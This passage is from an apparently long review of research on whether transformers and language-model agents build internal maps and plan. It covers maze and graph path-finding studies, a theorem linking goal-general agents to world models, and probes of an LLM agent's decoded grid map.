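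Spies and colleagues then switched individual connections on or off inside the models and checked whether the path fitted the altered maze. In one example, they switched on a connection that the maze lacked, and Terry's path changed to use it. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. The method may also contribute to the difference, because removing a feature leaves the tokens for the two squares in place, where later layers might still use them, while adding one sets it to its maximum at every semicolon, a stronger signal than any real connection gives. In Stan, adding worked 35 percent of the time. Removing always failed, but only because the test mazes had more connections than any Stan had trained on, and it could not solve them even before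 the change.

These edits show that the map affects the route, but not how the network computes the route from the map. A network that followed corridors and guessed at forks would also go through a new opening in a wall beside it. If adding a connection several squares ahead changed the network's first move, that would be better evidence of planning.

| Study | Evidence about the map | Evidence about use of the target |
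|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Probes read the stored edges | Causal scrubbing supports a climb from the goal |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Probes read the walls | One head attends to the end of the target's description |
| Spies and colleagues | Edits to connections change the route | The edits left the target alone |

### A shortcut on star-shaped graphs

Other transformers have failed at path-finding tasks that look easier than Brinkmann and colleagues' trees. One such task uses a path-star graph, in which several separate arms lead out from the start and the target is at the end of one. Suppose the arms are A → B → C and D → E → F, and the target is F. Reading backward from F gives E, then D, so the first move is to D.

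Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, on 200,000 such graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose an arm at random, so they were right about a fifth of the time when there were five arms.

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to teacher forcing, in which the network is trained to predict each node of the path given the correct nodes before it. Given D, it can find E by looking up a single edge, and then F in the same way. Only choosing the first node, D, requires looking ahead. The network soon learns the lookup, and after that only the first node provides a training signal for working backward. The network gets no credit for a partly correct chain of steps, because one wrong step usually leads to the wrong arm.

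They call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. To check for it, they placed the models on a randomly chosen arm. Almost all the models followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

Changing the training helped. The models learned the task much better when they had to write the path in reverse, which made every step a lookup. Hiding the earlier nodes during training, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the graph, worked on some of the easier graphs. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept ordinary training but inserted a later node of the path into the data as a hint. A pretrained language model could then solve graphs with two arms and a path length of 10 by generating its own hint first. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes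 that transformers of this kind can express a solution, but whether they can learn it through teacher forcing remains an open question.

### Search on larger graphs

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) avoided this shortcut by having the model predict only the next node. They trained small six-layer models on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes each. They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps a model must search to tell the right branch from the others.

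In randomly generated graphs, a lookahead of 1 or 2 is typical and longer ones are exponentially rarer. A model trained on such graphs did poorly even at a lookahead of 5, which its training data included. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced set in which all lookaheads were equally common and the answer could not be guessed from simple cues. A model trained on this set was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested. When they limited training to lookaheads of 12 or less, the model could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

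Saparov and colleagues traced which attention operations affected the answer and found that, in the successful models, each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it (or the set of nodes that can reach it). Each layer merges these sets. If A's set extends two steps to B, and B's set extends two steps further, then A's new set extends four steps. The reach can therefore double with every layer instead of growing by one edge, although the trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have. The network does this for all nodes at once, so in principle it needs the goal only to pick out the neighbor from which the goal is reachable.

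Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 nodes, larger models did not need noticeably less training to find the solution. Letting a model write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up, made the task easier, but larger graphs were still difficult. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyzes this kind of search theoretically and notes that it requires tracking visited nodes and deciding when to turn back.

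Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not produce robust search. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small networks trained from scratch on a single task, and they acknowledge that much larger networks might behave differently.

### Memorized routes or a general procedure

One thing that matters is whether the graph changes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, trained transformers on solved paths through one fixed graph, which the network had to store in its weights. In a simplified one-layer version, the score for moving from node i to node k with target t is

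score(k) = M[i, k] + V[t, k]

Training raises M for moves that occurred in the data and V for nodes that occurred on a path to that target. The rule is reactive because the network adds two stored numbers without computing later steps. It is more flexible than a list of routes because it can combine a known move with a known target in a new way.

The network can't join training paths to form a new route. Suppose the training paths are A → B → C, A → X → Y and C → D → E, and the network has to get from A to E. The training paths include moves from A to both B and X, but neither occurs on a path to E, so the network can only guess between them. Joining the first and third paths would give the answer, A → B → C → D → E. Full transformers also became much less accurate when a route required joining training paths. Return-conditioned models have the same difficulty when no recording covers a whole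 successful route.

Transformers trained on a fixed graph do not always learn such a limited rule. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) tested transformers on a memorized graph whose arms branch at every node. The transformers found paths with non-trivial accuracy even in parts of the graph that no training path came from.

New graphs don't guarantee a general procedure either. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify which pairs of nodes are connected, with no target. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for nodes up to 3^L steps apart. If each node has a record of every node within r steps, attention can link two nodes up to 2r steps apart, because their records overlap. Copying the other node's record then adds another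 r steps, so the reach triples with each layer.

Two layers should therefore handle distances up to 9. A standard two-layer transformer was almost perfect on new 20-node random graphs like those it was trained on. Yet it got almost no graph entirely right when the 20 nodes formed two separate chains of ten, where the longest distance is exactly 9. Ye and colleagues attribute such failures to a shortcut in which the network labels two nodes as connected if both have many neighbors. For connected pairs more than 9 steps apart, the general procedure gives the wrong answer, "not connected", so training on them reinforces the shortcut instead. When they removed graphs with such distances from the training data, the network succeeded on the chains, though leaving in a few of these graphs did no harm. Networks trained only on distances well below their limit failed at longer ones.

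Easy training examples also seem to matter. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies networks that follow a chain and learn only from whether the final answer is right. They learn an efficient procedure if the training data includes enough simple cases. A network trained on examples of at most four steps solved every test example, including some that needed eleven steps.

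The shape of the graphs may explain why Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to work backward and Bachmann and Nagarajan's did not, although both were given the correct earlier nodes during training. Trees have forks at many distances from the goal. A fork just above the goal requires only one backward step, so the network can learn that step first and add others later. A path-star graph has a single fork, at the full distance from the goal, so there is no easier version of the problem to learn first. The results of Saparov and colleagues fit this explanation, because a model trained on star graphs with arms of varying length learned to search reasonably well. However, that model was also trained on thousands of times more examples and did not have to predict later nodes.

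### Solved paths and recorded play

The path-finding networks learned from correct solutions, so computing the right route was the best way to predict the data. A decision transformer learns from recordings of mixed quality, in which many moves lead away from the goal, so searching for a good route helps it predict moves only when the recorded player took a good route.

A decision transformer with a long context could also learn something like the Clever Hans cheat, because its input during training includes the player's earlier actions. Once a recorded player has turned toward one end of a hallway, the model can predict the next step forward without any information about the target. MemoryDT behaved this way when it continued toward the wrong object after a wrong turn.

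## Whether success at many goals proves an internal model

The studies so far looked for models and plans by examining one network at a time. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) may offer a shortcut. It shows that, for a particular class of environments and goals, the choices of an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, however the agent was built or trained. The paper defines a world model as the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Anyone who has all of these can simulate the environment.

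### What the theorem assumes

The argument has three premises:

1. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities stay the same over time, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees the full state.
2. The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "eventually move right from A, then be at B on the next step", and either-or combinations of such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
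3. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. The agent does not randomize.

The conclusion is that someone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability p with

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.7 and a perfect agent, this bound is 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.046 at depth 201. For an agent with half the best success rate, the bound at depth 201 is still only 0.065, so deeper goals can make up for poor performance.

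The third premise is strong, though the proof needs only a small family of either-or goals for each transition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version in which each goal combines only two sequences, and also extends the theorem to agents that randomize and to environments they observe only partly.

### One either-or goal in numbers

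Suppose the floor at square A is slippery. A move right takes the agent to B with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it at A. A researcher who doesn't know the 0.7 picks a number k and gives the agent this goal:

- either move up first, and then have at most k of the next ten attempts to move right from A succeed
- or move down first, and then have more than k of them succeed

The agent returns to A after each attempt. Every attempt counts, so the agent can't improve its odds by trying again. Its only real decision is the first move, which amounts to a bet on the number of successes.

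| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Down |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Down |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Up |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Up |

The researcher raises k step by step and notes where the agent switches from down to up. A perfect agent switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, because any true probability from about 0.65 to 0.74 would produce the same switch. More attempts narrow this range. Each attempt adds two subgoals and the first move adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

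If δ is 0.5, the agent may take the worse bet as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. This is true at 6 and 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

Cifuentes sets a stricter limit for agents that randomize, requiring δ to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for its first move and then played perfectly would succeed half the time at every k. That is always at least half the best achievable rate, yet the agent's choices would give no information about the floor.

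### Why immediate goals are not enough

An agent whose goals must all be met on the next step only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve each goal. If it is told to reach B next, it moves right whether that works 90 percent or 20 percent of the time, as long as no other action works better. Its choices therefore show how the actions compare, but not how likely each one is to succeed.

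Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can do better with such an agent. Their proof considers environments where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability. The bet on the slippery floor avoids this problem because it compares the number of successes with a threshold the researcher controls.

A goal with a single "eventually", such as "eventually reach D", reveals little for a different reason. If every state is reachable from every other, an agent that wanders at random will reach D with probability 1, so it would score perfectly without knowing anything about the maze. The error bound reflects this, since it divides by zero at depth 1.

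### The small models against the premises

None of the small models in the earlier sections satisfies all the theorem's premises. MemoryDT has only two instructions and, in practice, a few distinguishable returns. The cheese-seeking maze solver and the Sokoban player have no goal input, so a researcher cannot give them two goals to choose between. The policies trained on OGBench's mazes can pursue hundreds of goals, but each goal is a single location. Those goals are hard because of the time limit, and the theorem's goals have no time limit except "on the next step".

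Some of the environments don't meet the premises either. A Sokoban box pushed into a corner stays there, so the agent can't return to earlier states, and a collision in Dynamic Obstacles ends the episode. Yet the evidence that an agent learned a model of its game is strongest for the Sokoban player, so the premises are sufficient for a model but not necessary.

The third premise is a problem for agents trained on narrow data. If the agent always fails at even one achievable goal in the class, δ is 1 and the bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues tested how much this matters in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior. Every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities, with an average error of 0.171 for the least experienced agents at depth 10 and 0.031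 for the most experienced at depth 600. For the least experienced agents, increasing the depth to 600 only reduced the error to 0.155, probably because what they had learned was inaccurate.

The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit model that they had estimated from the data. The procedure didn't have access to that model, so the result shows that a researcher can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone. The experiment doesn't test whether a network trained without an explicit model acquires one.

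A scalar return is the clearest mismatch, because a user can command a total of 10 but can't ask for a particular move to fail. In the earlier gamble, the ideal decision transformer was optimal for every achievable command, meaning that it chose the action most likely to produce the commanded return. Yet its choices contained no information about the risky action's odds.

### Information in the choices and information in the network

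Even an agent that meets every premise might be a lookup table. For the slippery floor, the table would list "down" for every k up to 6 and "up" from 7 onward. Together these entries imply a probability of about 0.7, but no entry contains that number and the agent never uses it. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the theorem establishes a world model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that a network computes future steps.

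An intervention could distinguish the two cases. If a network stores 0.7 and uses it to choose moves, lowering the stored value to 0.4 should change the first move from down to up at k = 4, 5 and 6, without changing it at other values of k. With the table, a researcher would have to edit those three entries separately to get the same result.

The best reply to the objection is that such a table would be far too large. Ten attempts can produce 1,024 different sequences of successes and failures, and an either-or goal can combine any selection of these sequences. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No training run could supply a separate answer for each goal, and no network could store them all. An agent that succeeds across the whole class of goals must work out its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious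 candidate.

This argument is persuasive for an agent that succeeds across the whole class of goals. But it adds assumptions about memory and training that aren't in the theorem, and it is weaker for the small family of goals that the proof uses. The bets on the slippery floor need only about ten entries, which any network could memorize.

Richens and colleagues also argue that the model must be encoded in the network's activations, because the activations determine the policy. This is true only of the activations taken across many runs. In a single run, the network has one goal and has to produce only one answer, so the rest of the model can stay in the weights. A probe of that run's activations might detect the chosen bet but not the 0.7.

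The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent has no internal model because it fails. An agent may know its environment well and still fail because it plans badly. A probe could then find knowledge that its choices don't reveal. Studying behavior and activations together guards against both mistakes.

### A language model agent examined from both sides

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with the walls, the goal and its own position marked. It reasoned in writing, gave one move and then received the updated grid. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from open floors to mazes without loops.

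The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest. Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference across 300 pairs of grids. A model that relied on memorized layouts, or favored moves in one direction, should have done worse on some of the changed grids.

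Distracting objects did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time.

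Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also be responsible, because it includes an explanation of how keys work and an instruction to get the key before trying to open a door. In either case, the detours don't show that the model misread the grid, because an agent with a perfect map could also make them if something other than the stated goal attracted it.

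To look for the map itself, the researchers trained probes to predict what was in a given square, using the square's coordinates and the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. A nonlinear probe reached 75.7 percent accuracy on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear one. The nonlinear probe found the goal's square in 83 to 99 percent of cases, depending on grid size, but it often marked neighboring squares as the goal too. Its best guess for the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

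Since the prompt contains the whole grid, these results mainly show that attention had gathered a rough copy of the grid at the end of the prompt. The gap between the probes could mean that the network stores the map nonlinearly, as Arghal and colleagues propose, or that the stronger probe computed more of the map itself. A control task would help distinguish these explanations.

Other probes tested for the distance to the goal and upcoming moves. The table compares nonlinear probes before and after the model writes out its reasoning.

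| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.16 steps | Off by 2.67 steps |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

As the agent reasons, it seems to replace some of the map with the decision it reaches. Longer plans were harder to decode. Before the agent reasoned, the best probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

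Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. If the goal is far to the right, "right" five times in a row is a good guess for anyone who knows where the agent and the goal are. The model also reasons afresh before every move, so it does not just carry out a plan made at the start of the episode. The probe may be predicting later decisions from the map, as an observer could with the lookup table in the small maze. Arghal and colleagues argue that their probe wasn't itself solving the maze, because a larger probe did no better, but with only 3,000 training examples the larger probe might have overfitted.

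### Where the behavior and the decoded map disagree

Arghal and colleagues also worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. If the model acts on a faulty map, some of its mistakes should match the best moves on that map.

| Grid size | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
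|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, the decoded map accounts for 57.9 percent of the mistakes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of this agreement must be accidental, because misplacing the agent or the goal will make some bad moves look good. Repeating the comparison with randomly displaced maps would show how much is accidental.

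Among moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6 percent were right in the real grid at the smallest size and 61.1 percent at the largest, so the model was evidently using better information than the probe had recovered. In the mazes without loops, the hardest condition, the decoded map explained only 37.4 percent of the mistakes.

Patching did not settle whether the model uses the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and in the correct move, then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once did change it, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer.

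Both successes have simple explanations. Replacing the activations at every layer for the grid's tokens is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid as input, and replacing them at every layer just before the answer may only copy a decision already made. The failures are ambiguous too, because later layers can draw again on the unpatched grid or the written reasoning. The study therefore shows that the map can be read from the model but not that it affects the action, which Arghal and colleagues acknowledge as an open problem.

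### The same mazes in two formats

If a language model builds a map of a maze, it should be able to use that map no matter how the prompt describes the maze. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models from 2025, presenting mazes either as a list of connections between squares or as a grid of characters. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved, out of 50 of each size, when the prompt told the model to reason step by step.

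| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, grid | 9 × 9, list | 9 × 9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack robust spatial world models. The results rule out a map that works equally well from either format, at least for the first three models, but they don't show at what point the difference arises. The list states which moves are possible, while the model has to work them out from the characters in the grid. A model could fail at that step and still reason well about mazes it reads correctly. Li and colleagues did not examine activations, and they note that the models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently.

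The instruction to reason mattered just as much. Without it, Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved none of the 5 × 5 lists. The theorem is about policies, and here the prompt determines whether the same weights produce a competent policy or a useless one. When the model does reason, some of the computation happens in the text. Gemini-2.5-Flash, asked to compare distances in a maze, wrote out a breadth-first search, and wrote it out again when Li and colleagues repeated the question later in the same prompt. Li and colleagues interpret this as a failure to build up knowledge of the maze, but a model that can reread the maze has little need to retain its earlier answer.

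In both studies, the prompt describes the environment completely, so a researcher who recovered the transition probabilities from the model's choices would only recover information already in the prompt. A closer test of the theorem would let a language model learn a slippery grid by moving around in it, then offer it bets like the one above while probing for the probability. Current results suggest the learning would be the hard part. When Arghal and colleagues hid the unexplored squares, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model when they tested it, avoided the walls but still went toward the dead ends.
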